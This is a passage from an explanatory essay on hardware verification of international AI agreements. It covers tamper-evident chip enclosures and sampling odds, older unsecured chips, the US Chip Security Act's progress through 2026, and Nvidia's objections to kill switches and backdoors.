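The layers are also less independent than the simple calculation assumes. A government that can intimidate one engineer into silence can probably intimidate the others too, which weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. Taps and sensors may send their data to the same trusted cluster, in which case an attack on it would compromise both. According to RAND's working paper, owners will probably be able to get around all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

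### Tamper evidence

Chip designers usually try to make tampering impossible or very expensive. Tamper evidence is a more modest goal, since the owner may be able to break into the chip but can't hide having done so. There is a good case for making this the standard for an AI agreement, because an inspecting government mainly needs to learn of a violation in time to respond. Whether the chip could have prevented the violation may not matter much.

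The scale of AI training helps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so an owner would have to tamper with many enclosures. If the owner has tampered with a fraction f of them and inspectors examine n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the enclosures show signs of tampering, examining 60 gives a 95% chance of finding one. This is true whether the data centre has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If the inspectors notice tampering only half the time, they need to examine about 120.

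The working paper notes that governments could presume a violation if a party does not cooperate, as they do under nuclear non-proliferation rules. Refusing an inspection would then also count as evidence against the owner.

Tamper evidence only helps with attacks that leave marks. An attacker can install DDRop's interposer in minutes and might remove it just as quickly, so tamper-evident seals would have to cover the whole server. Software attacks leave no physical trace, so the firmware would still need outside review.

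Tamper-evident seals also don't protect secrets very well. Inspectors who discover an illegal training run halfway through can demand that it stop, but they can't undo a theft if a broken seal shows that someone has copied a model's weights. Governments that want to run each other's models on their own soil would therefore need a much stronger enclosure than governments that only want to count chips.

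Enclosures can also break by accident. If one in a thousand does each year, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 100 broken seals a year, or two a week. The parties would need to agree in advance how many breaks count as suspicious, or a cheat could pass off tampering as accidents.

### Development time and existing chips

New secure hardware would take years to design, test and manufacture, so it will probably arrive too late if governments wait for a crisis before they start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore recommends starting development as soon as possible, and argues that US export controls and companies' desire to protect their models could lead to funding for much of the work.

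Millions of AI chips without such hardware are already in use. They matter less the faster new, secure chips outnumber them. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and all new chips were secure, the old ones would make up one eighth of the total after three years. But they could still do as much as they can today, which includes training very powerful models.

Governments could also add protection to existing chips. RAND's working paper says inspectors could retrofit some network taps and power sensors, though the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Location checks may need only software. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, an article supporting the bill of that name, describes how a small team of software engineers built a ping-based check on an H100 in a few weeks. A prototype like this shows that the check can work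 on an honest owner's chip, but not that it would withstand an owner who wants to defeat it.

The working paper also warns of abuse. A system that can inspect every large AI project could be used to steal secrets, and it could slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. The paper suggests limiting the system to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

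### The Chip Security Act

US export controls may create the first legal requirement for verification in AI chips. In May 2025 eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require a way to check where exported AI chips are, because smugglers have been taking restricted chips into China.

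The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement, that within a year of the bill becoming law the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. Ping-based location checks and periodic audits at the customer's site would both qualify, and the department would choose. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners can prepare for periodic visits and argues that inspections should be random. The objection is sound, because the sampling calculation for tamper evidence also fails if the owner knows which machines the inspectors will examine.

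Nvidia has given different impressions of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the interview, which Foster gave to MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions, so this is only Foster's account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, similarly quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop".

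The bill gained momentum in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly stepped down over his relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said a consensus was developing on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

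On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. He had not signalled support before (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed to include the bills, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

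Nvidia has started to introduce some tracking itself. On 30 November it announced that some of its cloud customers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. On 3 December Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, after saying in May 2025 that there was no evidence of this.

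The act deals with where chips are, so it would not verify an agreement on AI. A chip in an approved data centre could still be training a forbidden model. The act would also serve only one government, which can impose conditions on its own exporters without needing anyone else's trust. But it could still give engineers practical experience with location checks and give researchers a reason to attack them.

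### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia's public objections go beyond feasibility. In August 2025 David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that either would be a single point of failure, because hackers and hostile governments could learn to use it too. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which a researcher found a serious flaw.

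The attacks on GPUs partly support this argument. GPUBreach subverted Nvidia's driver, and a driver that could switch off thousands of GPUs would be a very attractive target. But a location check doesn't need a kill switch or a backdoor, and the act doesn't require either, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Transformer suggests that Nvidia treats location checks, kill switches and backdoors as one problem because any of them could make customers abroad stop trusting it.

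*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the act that tries to meet these concerns. The draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and requires the commerce secretary to make sure the new mechanisms don't create exploitable weaknesses. It postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting data on their operation, until after a feasibility study and a review of how the first measures have worked. Collecting data on a chip's operation would come much closer to treaty verification than tracking its location does.

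Nvidia's argument applies more strongly to measures that may come next. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. FlexHEGs could enforce similar licences. Even the requirement to install an update every three months would let whoever signs the updates shut chips down by withholding new ones. Requiring several governments to approve each change would make abuse harder but might delay an urgent security fix.

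China was suspicious before any of this became law. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and referred to American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's hostile reaction in July 2026, when the act and two other bills moved towards inclusion in the defence bill.

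Tracking that Congress imposes to keep chips out of China is unlikely to convince China that American chips can provide unbiased evidence. To verify a later agreement, the two governments would probably need hardware that both had helped design, or evidence that doesn't depend on data reported by the chips.
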